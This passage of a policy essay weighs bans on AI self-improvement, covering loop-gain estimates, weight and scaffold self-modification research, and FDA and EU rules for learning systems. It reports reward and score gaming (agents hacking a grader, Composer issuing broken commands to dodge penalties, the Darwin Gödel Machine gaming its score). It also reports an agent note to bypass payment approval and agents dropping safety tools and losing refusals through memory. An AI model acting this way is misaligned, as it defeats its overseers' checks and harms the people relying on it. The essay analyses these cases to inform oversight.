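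$$1 \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon > 0.15.$$

Each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research that much more productive.

The available evidence suggests less. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain, and Opus 4.8 stood 16 points higher on the index. Spread evenly over those points, the gain is $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$, or 9 per cent a point. This gives a loop gain of about $0.09 \times 6.5 \approx 0.59$, which would multiply an initial improvement by about 2.4 but is too low for improvement to sustain itself.

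I wouldn't be the only reader to find this less reassuring than it first looks.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. But 9 per cent is an average, and they think the effect has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight of the 16 points, it would have averaged about 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

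### Chips, experiments and time

Better ideas help only if a laboratory can test them, and testing requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and the rest on final training runs. A laboratory that doubled its number of AI researchers without buying more chips might mostly end up with more experiments waiting to run.

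Some improvements to algorithms also pay off only at a larger scale. In an extreme case, capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T,$$

where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $T$ is training compute. With $T$ fixed at 10, raising $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, and raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. More compute means more buildings and more electricity, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

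Uneven progress can stall the loop too. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost only halves. After that, further progress depends on the process AI hasn't improved.

How fast capability can grow also depends on how long each cycle takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that capability can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the time between generations falls rapidly towards zero. If one generation takes six months, the next three and the next six weeks, halving each time, then infinitely many fit into a year. If no generation can take less than a month, at most twelve fit. Since pre-training alone now takes weeks or months, a literal explosion looks unlikely under current methods, though twelve generations in a year would still be alarming.

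These limits may loosen as AI spreads through the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes the extra research that higher output pays for. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years, and bottlenecks don't prevent it if automation spreads fast enough. This is compatible with the lower estimate for today's loop (Basil Halperin worked on both papers), because the simulation starts with software research already fully automated. The second premise is therefore unproven for now, but quite plausible if the first comes true.

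### Testing that falls behind

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He warned that this progress, if left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. A loop gain well below 1 could still produce the speed-up he describes.

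Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the worry as a gap,

$$G(t) = C_{\mathrm{AI}}(t) - C_{\mathrm{control}}(t),$$

between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions can monitor, restrain and interrupt. The gap widens whenever the first grows faster than the second. They add two cautions: nobody has a common unit for the two quantities, and a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because the safeguards may have had room to spare.

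Suppose a thorough safety review takes three months. If a new generation of models appears every year, reviewers can finish checking one model long before it helps build the next. If a new generation appears every month, three more will exist by the time the review ends, each built with help from a model that nobody had finished checking.

Flaws could also accumulate. Suppose each generation has a 5 per cent chance of picking up a serious flaw that the tests miss, and that its successors inherit it, perhaps because the flawed model writes their training data or grades their answers. The chance of a hidden flaw after ten generations is

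$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

People would have a decade to notice an inherited flaw at one generation a year, but less than a year at one generation a month. Salib's example of a metal-bending AI suggests that problems could arise even without an inherited flaw, because each successor may learn a slightly different goal from the same reward.

A defender of the loop can answer that slow tests would slow it down, because in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* a gain counts only if it survives evaluation. But the loop only needs tests of capability. A company can find out fairly quickly whether a new model writes better training code, and with competitors close behind, it might well put that model to work while still searching for hidden flaws. The company also can't count on the tests staying intact. Amodei recounts that in the Hugging Face incident, the agents tried to hack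 into the grader that scored their performance.

AI might speed up safety work as well. Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, sees a chance to use recursive self-improvement to make AI development safer. This hope is reasonable, since AI reviewers could read far more logs than people can. But Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration to come first in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. It is hard to check whether a model is hiding something, so safety research could gain less from recursive self-improvement than capability research does. AI reviewers might also share the flaws they are looking for.

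### Harm that nobody can undo

Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao are among the computer scientists who have warned that AI able to copy and improve itself on its own might endanger humanity's survival within our lifetime, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. Amodei describes a more concrete scenario, in which a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, takes over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He worries that this could happen within six to twelve months. It would be a disaster, but the world could probably recover.

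The fourth premise requires a worse outcome, of which Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three kinds: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. For a catastrophe to end in one of these, harm has to start, spread, overcome every attempt to stop it, and then defeat every attempt at recovery. Evidence for one step isn't evidence for the next. People live all over the world in very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster might leave many of them able to rebuild.

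However, people could permanently lose influence without a disaster, by handing over one decision after another to AI until they had no realistic way of taking them back. This might happen in AI research itself. If a company's engineers no longer understood how its models were built, the company could find it very hard to return to building them without AI.

Supporters of a ban can also point out that the premise is only about what may happen. Legislators can repeal a mistaken ban, but nobody can reverse an extinction, so even a small chance of extinction counts for a lot. This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't settle how large the chance must be to justify a ban. Delay can also do permanent harm. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

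### Forbidding the loop or managing it

Some people think there is nothing here to forbid yet. Scientific American describes researchers who believe that nobody fundamentally understands intelligence and that the flexible reasoning AI still lacks will take longer than expected to engineer. In a METR survey from August 2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple its pace by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. Those forecasts are now more than a year old. Even if the danger is distant, that is a weak objection to a narrow ban, because forbidding something that nobody can do does little harm. It is a much better objection to a broad ban, which would restrict useful work now to prevent a distant danger.

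Others take the danger seriously but would rather manage it. Amodei wants to control the pace of AI development without halting it. Under his proposal, independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He says recursive self-improvement should be pursued very carefully, "if at all", so he differs from supporters of a ban partly in degree.

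Clune goes further and considers self-improving AI inevitable, so he concludes that careful people should build it. If he is right, a ban would mostly leave the work to somebody else. But Anthropic, in a passage that Stuff quotes, calls recursive self-improvement "not inevitable". At present the largest loops need enormous data centres, which governments can find and regulate much more easily than a program that runs on a laptop.

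A ban is attractive because it doesn't depend on repeated good judgement. If self-improvement is managed instead, somebody has to decide whether each new generation is safe enough, often with a product waiting, and has to decide faster as the cycles get shorter. A clear ban would remove that decision. An inspector would still have to decide whether a particular activity was banned, and would probably need the same inside access that Amodei proposes for his evaluators.

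The argument also fits the narrowest bans poorly, because they could leave a self-amplifying loop of AI improvement in place. In the basic model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, cutting spending or computing power slows progress without changing whether the loop amplifies itself. A waiting period lengthens the cycle, which slows amplification but doesn't stop it. To stop it, a rule would have to reduce how much AI contributes to research or how much of that contribution reaches the next model. A ban on fully autonomous self-improvement, such as Bengio's, needn't do either. A company could have engineers quickly and competently approve the AI's work at every step and still run a self-amplifying loop without breaking the rule.

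## Learning after release: changes to a system's own weights

The simplest ban would be "no AI system may alter its own weights". It is narrow, because it doesn't cover memory, prompts or tool code, but it looks easy to enforce. A model's weights are normally stored in a file, so an inspector with last month's copy could check in minutes whether any had changed, without having to decide whether the model had become more capable. However, weights change after release for many reasons, most of them routine.

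### How the weights of a released model change

Usually, somebody retrains a released model on a schedule. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank on regulation, gives the example of a personnel department that periodically retrains its recruitment software on the last twelve months of applications. In online learning, the model instead learns from a continuous stream of observations, seeing each one once. *CLaaS* (2026) presents such a system, which learns from feedback on its predictions in everyday use. Test-time training also changes the weights, but usually only temporarily.

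In all of these, people or a fixed program decide what the model learns from. Researchers have also built models that write their own training examples, and in November 2026 a group described one that edits its own weights directly.

The rule would forbid almost nothing if "alter" is read strictly, because in ordinary training a separate program writes the new weights. If that program counts as part of the system, the rule would forbid every product that retrains itself automatically.

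### SEAL, a model that writes its own lessons

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL that comes much closer to what the rule's supporters have in mind. In their main experiment, a model with 7 billion weights reads a short factual passage and writes a list of things that follow from it. They call this text a self-edit. A training program then fine-tunes the model on it,

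$$\theta' \leftarrow \mathrm{SFT}(\theta, \mathrm{SE}),$$

where $\theta$ is the old set of weights, $\mathrm{SE}$ the self-edit, $\mathrm{SFT}$ supervised fine-tuning, and $\theta'$ the new set. The researchers take the passage away and ask the updated model questions about it.

An outer loop rewards the model for writing useful self-edits. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each one to see which copy answers questions best. They then train the original model to write more self-edits like those that produced the best copies. After two rounds, they test the model on new passages. The scores below are percentages of questions answered correctly without the passage in view.

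| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the raw passage barely helped. Having the model restate the passage first helped a good deal, and rewarding good restatements added another 7.3 points in the single-passage test. In that test, the model scored slightly higher with its own restatements than with GPT-4.1's, which is striking because GPT-4.1 is far larger.

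A second experiment used visual puzzles. This time the model chose from a menu of settings: whether to rotate or resize the example puzzles, how fast to learn, and how many times to go over the material. Its choices led to a correct answer in 20 per cent of attempts before the outer loop and 72.5 per cent (29 of 40) after it. The researchers had picked the eight puzzles because a model of this size could solve them with the right settings, and a configuration designed by people solved all eight.

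SEAL is recursive on a small scale, because its outer loop makes the model better at producing the edits that change it, but the gains shrank after the second round. SEAL also suffers from catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what the weights held before. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the weights on one passage after another, the model's scores on earlier passages gradually fell. SEAL had no safeguard against this. *STABLE* (2025) later added a gate that tests each proposed edit and rejects it or scales it down if it would do too much damage.

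People still controlled most of the process. They chose the passages, supplied the questions and reference answers, and started every run. Each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, so the method takes a lot of computing time. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a later version could write its own test questions as well as its training material, which would let it learn from text for which nobody has prepared questions.

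### How far the technique had come by late 2026

The most encouraging result on forgetting comes from Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. Their method uses the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a question and an expert's worked example, while the student is given only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its word-by-word probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the two differ only in whether they are given the example, the student never has to move far from what it already does.

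A model trained this way learned three skills in turn (science questions, using software tools and clinical reasoning) and kept each one while learning the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model lost the earlier skills. The method also taught a model about natural disasters that had happened after its original training. That model got 89 per cent of answers fully correct, compared with 80 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning and 91 per cent for a model that could look up the correct article. However, training takes about four times as long, and some forgetting remains.

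In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a closely related method to train a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 33 to 56 per cent after the first stage but had fallen back to 34 by the end. Tool use finished at 10 per cent, down from 49 per cent before any of this training. One variant collapsed altogether. With a more established form of reinforcement learning, which scores whole answers instead of individual words, the model learned more slowly but finished above its starting point in every subject.

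The method Wang and colleagues tested comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which reports a better balance between learning and forgetting than that older approach. But the paper made that comparison after training on a single coding task, and Wang and colleagues found that the damage builds up over several tasks. They did not test Shenfeld and colleagues' version, which learns from worked examples, so their findings don't overturn its three-skill result. I would still want to see that result hold over a longer sequence before relying on it.

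Forgetting can also be less complete than it looks. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training models on twenty facts, one after another. Sometimes a model stopped using an earlier fact even though its internal probabilities still showed a trace of it. An inspector who only asked the model questions might wrongly conclude that the fact was gone from its weights.

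In November, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could edit its own weights without training. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the researchers gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, a set of marked answers to practice mathematics problems, and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. The model could test an edit on itself up to 20 times and then submit or withdraw it. It submitted three edits in eight sessions under the main protocol. The best raised accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent, another added 4 points, and the third made no significant difference. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

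This is the nearest thing yet to a literal breach of "no AI system may alter its own weights", but it is modest. Each session began from the original weights, so no improvement built on another, and nobody appeared to have replicated it by late November. The researchers want a person to approve every model made this way.

Retraining after release is ordinary engineering, but models that choose changes to their own weights are still laboratory demonstrations, mostly using small or medium-sized models and a narrow target test. Nothing published so far shows such a model improving itself over many rounds without getting worse at other tasks.

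### Four cases

Under the looser reading, a spam filter that retrains every night on the messages its users have marked as junk breaks the rule each time, because nobody reviews the new weights. But the filter doesn't choose its examples, and it can only sort mail. A spammer might make it worse at sorting but couldn't make it good at anything else, so a sensible ban would exempt it.

The stakes are higher for a medical device that adapts to the hospital where it is installed. Suppose a device that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis adjusts its weights to the local population. A bad adjustment could kill someone, but forbidding all adjustment could leave the device badly suited to its patients. Adjustment should be allowed if the manufacturer has fixed in advance what may change and tests every adjustment against known cases, because the danger is then the familiar one of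 a faulty device.

Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor, is harder to classify. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor collects users' reactions, turns them into rewards, updates the weights, checks the result against a set of tests and releases it, as often as every five hours. According to Cursor's own figures from a trial, users' code kept 2.28 per cent more of the model's edits and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. Small, steady gains like these make continual learning attractive.

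Cursor designs the rewards, but the model's behaviour also affects which changes are selected. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example carried no penalty. It was then influencing its own training data, though no one had asked it to. It also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, and its rate of editing would have kept falling if engineers hadn't noticed and changed the reward. Composer should be allowed, on condition that somebody tests each version and watches for such behaviour.

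In SEAL, the model explicitly chooses how it is trained, but a ban should treat the two experiments differently. In the puzzle experiment, the model picked from a short menu of options that people had written, and a company could test all of them beforehand. In the reading experiment, it could write any text to train on. That is harmless when a small model is learning encyclopaedia passages, but a ban should cover a powerful model that has the same freedom and also writes its own exam.

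| Case | Who selects the change | Was its scope fixed beforehand? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter retrained nightly | Users, through a fixed program | Yes | Allow |
| Medical device adapting to a hospital | The manufacturer's plan, applied to local data | Yes, with tested limits | Allow within the limits |
| Coding model updated from feedback | The company, with some influence from the model | Partly | Allow if people test each version |
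| Model choosing from a menu of training settings | The model | Yes | Allow |
| Model writing its own training data freely | The model | No | Forbid without specific approval |

Weights change in every row, so a rule based on whether weights change would not distinguish between these cases. A more useful rule would depend on who selects the change and whether anyone fixed its scope beforehand.

The word "own" is as ambiguous here as "itself" is in the proposed bans. On 2 November, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had edited 0.016 per cent of the weights of a much smaller model, raising that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* adds that Astra was fixing a known bug, and that the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez thinks its ability probably came from training on earlier experiments by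 people. Astra did not change its own weights, though. Zweiger and colleagues also mention a version of SEAL in which one model writes the edits and another receives them. A company could comply with a ban on self-modification by keeping two copies of a model and having each retrain the other.

Even the file comparison can miss learning after release. SEAL's fine-tuning trains a small set of extra numbers that work alongside the original weights, so the original file can stay unchanged. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) proposes a different way for a model to keep learning without changing the file its developer released, so an inspector comparing files would find no difference. The purpose is respectable, since safety reviews and test reports refer to that exact file and a new file would leave them out of date.

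### How regulators already handle systems that learn

Medical regulators faced this problem years ago. A manufacturer normally needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a device. That rule suits a hip replacement better than a program that improves with data. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with their first application, and it authorises the changes listed in the plan in advance (Ropes & Gray, 2024).

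A plan has three parts: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and an assessment of their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The sepsis device's plan might allow it to retrain on local records if it still caught at least 95 per cent of a fixed set of past cases. If an update caught only 93 per cent, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. The FDA's guidance also covers when a change still requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

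The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or medicine. Before such a system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. If someone later makes a "substantial modification", the result counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. According to CERRE, a modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which it was assessed.

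Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes these systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The test does not depend on whether the weights change, or on whether a person or a program makes the change. A nightly update therefore needs no new assessment if it stays within the documented limits, but even a single manual change may well need one if it goes outside them.

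This is close to the distinction that the four cases suggest, but it has weaknesses. A provider can avoid later checks by describing its future changes broadly. Limits on one system may also fail to protect the systems connected to it. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery and another, from a different supplier, uses the rating to set its alarms on the ward. The first program's supplier retrains it on more recent patients, as the supplier's plan allows, and the ratings become more accurate. But the second supplier tested the alarms against the old ratings, so they may now go off too late.

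The European version has also had little testing, because the high-risk rules will apply only from late 2027 or 2028. The Act exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this exemption remains after this summer's revision. A laboratory that let an unreleased model rewrite itself would therefore mostly be outside these provisions.

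### Could a general-purpose model have limits agreed in advance?

A sepsis alarm has one job, so its maker can specify what a good update looks like, but general-purpose models have no such specification. CERRE points out that they usually lack an assessment against a stated purpose, which the European test needs as its starting point. A model that also acts as an agent may take on high-risk work that no one assigned to it.

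Regulators could limit the size of the change instead. European guidelines for general-purpose models already use computing power to judge whether a modification is significant. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, objects that some modifications that matter a great deal need little computing. Astra's edit, for example, changed about one weight in 6,000 and multiplied a test score by six.

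Limiting the subject matter doesn't work well either. When Wang and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics, one version's score on a set of logic puzzles fell from 82 to 75 per cent. The worst side effects appeared in subjects moderately close to the training material, where nobody would necessarily think to look. (The older reinforcement-learning method did much less damage, so a plan might reasonably specify the method as well as the data.)

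The remaining option is to limit the results of updates. A developer could agree in advance, for example, that after every update the model must still refuse to help with a bioweapon, stop when told to, and score within a point of the original on a long list of tests. STABLE's gate is a small version of this, and Cursor already runs tests before each release. The tests would have to cover safety directly. Shenfeld and colleagues checked for forgetting with six standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and coding, none of which measures whether a model still refuses dangerous requests.

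Small losses can add up just as small gains do, so the tests would also need a fixed point of comparison. If each version could score up to 0.1 points lower than the previous one on a safety test, a model updated every five hours could lose more than three points in a week and about 14 in a month without breaking the limit. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have together become a substantial one, but would otherwise leave routine updates alone. Its members include Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from that exemption, but the suggestion is still a good one. Comparing every version with the original as well would catch the drift sooner.

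Such limits could work for a model like Composer, whose developer selects the data and can withdraw a bad version within hours. They would be much weaker for a model that selects its own changes, because it could learn to pass the agreed tests just as Composer learned to avoid its penalties. Such a model would need tests it had never trained on and could not influence, but no set of tests will cover everything a general-purpose model can do.

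## Memory, prompts and tool code: changes outside the weights

A company could comply fully with a ban on weight changes and still run an agent that behaves very differently from one month to the next. An agent's behaviour depends on both its weights and its scaffold, which Ren and colleagues write as $\theta$ and $\Sigma$, and the scaffold could change while the weights stayed fixed.

An agent can change its scaffold in several ways. It can store a memory, such as a customer's delivery address, or save a routine that worked. It can edit the standing instructions it receives at the start of every session. It can write a new tool (a small program it can run later), or rewrite the code that governs how it works, for instance how many attempts it makes at a problem before answering.

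In practice, memory, prompts and tool code overlap. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how records of successful attempts turn into strategies and then into procedures that the agent can call on. According to the survey, the safety problem begins when this promotion changes the material's authority or scope. For example, if an agent turns one customer's refund into a saved rule, that rule affects every later customer.

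### One update, step by step

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes the notes of an agent tasked with predicting which research papers a conference would accept. The agent had written itself a tool for storing and retrieving notes, although nobody had told it to keep a memory.

Version 66 of the agent accepted 94 per cent of the papers in one batch and was right about only 52 per cent of them. Version 64 had been right about 61 per cent. A scoring program that the agent could not edit produced these figures. The agent's model then read them and stored a note that an earlier attempt to make the reviews less harsh had gone too far. Just under three minutes later, it recorded revised reviewing instructions that now listed specific grounds for rejection and required it to reject borderline papers. The next version would start with those instructions and could look up the note.

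The agent's weights never changed. Its notes are in plain English, whereas the lessons SEAL writes for itself end up in its weights, where nobody can read them.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a rewrite would help before making it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system starts with a single coding agent, a Python program built around a frozen language model. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files.

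In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a feature that might have helped, and writes it into its own code. This creates a new agent, which attempts 10 programming tasks and, if it does well enough, a larger set. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Even a version that scores worse than its parent can stay, because a later improvement may build on it.

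After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in Python projects, up from 20 per cent for the original. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements were sensible and fairly ordinary, such as an editor that could replace a few words instead of a whole file, and a routine for making several attempts and choosing the best. The system also sometimes gamed its score instead of getting better at the task.

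Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting. Its gains tapered off quickly, which suggests that the improved agents were better at improving themselves.

The gains also carried over to other models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, found the same with a successor system. The table below shows the percentage of SWE-bench tasks each model solved, first with the original scaffold and then with the evolved one. The two studies used different samples of tasks.

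| System | Model | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used during evolution | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Darwin | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Darwin | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B, used during evolution | 68.3 | 78.3 |
| Mendel | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| Mendel | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0 | 75.0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved three times as many tasks in the evolved scaffold as in the original, although no one had changed its weights or adapted the scaffold to it. A safety evaluator who had tested it only in the original scaffold would have badly underestimated it.

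The Mendel system changes the evidence an agent sees before rewriting itself. In the Darwin system, the agent works from a single failure. A Mendel agent can compare its attempts at two different tasks or compare its attempt with that of an unrelated agent. Comparing across tasks helps to separate a real weakness from a chance failure. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the Mendel system raised a fairly small model's score from 51 to 93 per cent in about 40 hours on eight high-end chips. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, an earlier successor to the Darwin system, reached 78 per cent with the same number of tests and rewrites.

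Not every gain carries over to other tasks. The scaffold that the Huxley system evolved on Polyglot did slightly worse than the original on a harder set of software tasks, while the Mendel scaffold did better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they repeated their runs too few times to know how much the results vary.

In the Darwin system, agents could not change the human-written procedure for working out what to improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues let agents rewrite that procedure too, while the agents learned to judge papers and design training rewards for a simulated robot. Zhang's team then applied the evolved procedure to a new task, grading answers to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. Over 50 rounds, it typically produced a grader with about 62 per cent accuracy, while the original procedure typically produced one that scored zero.

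This is recursive self-improvement on a small scale, though the zero exaggerates the gain, because the original grader failed by not giving its answers in the required format. The head start also mostly disappeared in longer runs. After 200 rounds in which the procedure could keep changing, agents that began with the evolved version reached 64 per cent and those that began from scratch reached 61, a difference that could easily be chance. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

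Some of this work is cheap. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a full run of Gödel Agent, an earlier system, cost about $15. Another system, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its own tools during a job. A general ban on scaffold changes would therefore have to cover hobbyists and ordinary software firms as well as the owners of large data centres.

### How experience can make an agent less safe

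Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents stay safe as they accumulate memories and tools. One agent, built on a large coding model with frozen weights, spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and saving the strategies it learned, which covered how to complete programming jobs and included nothing about malicious code. Before these rounds, it refused 99.4 per cent of requests for malicious code. With access to the saved strategies, it refused only 54.4 per cent, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

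Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too much on past experience. When they told the agent that its memories were for reference only, its refusal rate recovered to 66.9 per cent, still far below where it started.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memory. In a simulation of customer service, an agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had adopted the rule that refunds lead to good ratings, and its behaviour deteriorated sharply. The researchers tested it with only ten questions at a time, so this timing is approximate. They also wrote 40 cases in which the memories favoured a harmful shortcut. In one, a medical agent that had earned good feedback by reassuring people told a user with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing. Several leading models of the time took the shortcut in more than 60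 per cent of cases with the memories, and in none without them. The researchers wrote these memories to mislead, so the results show that the problem can occur but give little indication of how often it would.

Tools caused different problems. An agent might write a program for unpacking archives and later use it on an archive rigged to overwrite system files. In 25 such tests across eight models, agents behaved unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time on average. In about half of those failures the tool was vulnerable, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Agents were even worse at spotting malicious code hidden in software from the internet. Even the best model rejected such software in only 7 per cent of cases, though a simple instruction to check for danger raised that to 69 per cent.

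Later work supports the main finding about memory. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents in a simulated household stored experiences only from harmless tasks, yet early on they became much more likely to carry out harmful requests. They never recovered, and in runs of more than 800 steps they kept getting worse. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), attacks succeeded much less often once the researchers removed the accumulated memory. This is encouraging because deleting a memory is much easier than reversing a change that training has spread across billions of weights.

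### Two agents in an accounts department

Suppose two agents help run a company's accounts. Agent A has frozen weights and instructions to get a manager's approval for any payment above £1,000. The manager is slow and always says yes, so Agent A saves a note to skip the approval step for regular suppliers. Agent B fine-tunes itself on ten spelling corrections and stops misspelling "accommodate".

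A rule against changing weights forbids what Agent B did and permits what Agent A did, when it should do the opposite. A rule against every lasting change forbids both, along with the note about kilometres and every other use of memory, so nobody could sell a useful assistant under it.

A supporter of the weights rule might reply that Agent B's update is riskier than it looks. Shao and colleagues found that models became less safe after training on data they had generated themselves, even when it contained nothing explicitly harmful. Training on ten spelling corrections is unlikely to have that effect, but nobody could confirm this by reading the new weights. That is a good reason to test Agent B after its update, but it doesn't address the risk from Agent A, which could send a large sum to a fraudster the same afternoon.

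The cases of the two agents suggest a narrower rule that would bar a system from altering its own oversight controls, objectives or permissions. According to Stan, one half of Khanna's bill already takes roughly this form.

| Change an agent makes to itself | Rule about weights | Rule about every lasting change | Rule about controls, objectives and permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note to skip the approval step | Permits | Forbids | Forbids, if it covers bypassing |
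| Training on ten spelling corrections | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |
| Note that a user prefers kilometres | Permits | Forbids | Permits |
| Better tool for editing code | Permits | Forbids | Permits |
| Wider access to the company's files | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |

The first row shows that the word "alter" is too narrow. Agent A gave itself a reason to ignore its instructions without editing them, so they still require a manager's approval. The rule should therefore forbid agents from altering, disabling or bypassing their controls.

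### Building the rule into software

This rule is easier to state than a ban on self-improvement because a developer can list what the rule protects before releasing an agent. The list might include the approval limit, the logs, the off switch and the folders the agent may open. An inspector would only have to check that each item was unchanged and still worked, without measuring capability, as with Khanna's controls clause.

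Developers can also enforce much of it without relying on the agent to comply. A note in Agent A's memory can override an approval limit that exists only in its prompt, but the note has no effect on the payment if the bank's software rejects every payment above £1,000 that lacks a manager's electronic signature. The same safeguard would help with honest mistakes, because an agent that wrongly "remembered" the manager's approval would still lack the signature. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) cites a benchmark, EAL-Bench, on how false memories of authorisation can lead agents to take unauthorised actions.

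The general method is to keep the controls where the agent's account cannot change them, such as on a separate machine, and to let the agent add to its logs but never delete them. An inspector could then log in with the agent's credentials and try to raise the approval limit. If the attempt succeeded, the company would have broken the rule, even if the agent had never tried to raise the limit itself.

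Researchers already do some of this. The Mendel agents rewrote themselves inside sealed environments with no network access and could read the host computer's files but not change them. Agents in the Darwin system cannot alter the procedure that selects them. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a part that no agent can modify and that could evaluate and halt the rest.

An arrangement like this reduces flexibility. An agent that may edit its entire codebase, including its safety checks, would not comply until its developer moved the checks elsewhere. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents that keep their most useful tools may gradually eliminate safety tools, presumably because checks slow them down. Moving the checks to a machine outside the agents' control would prevent them from doing this.

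### Borderline cases

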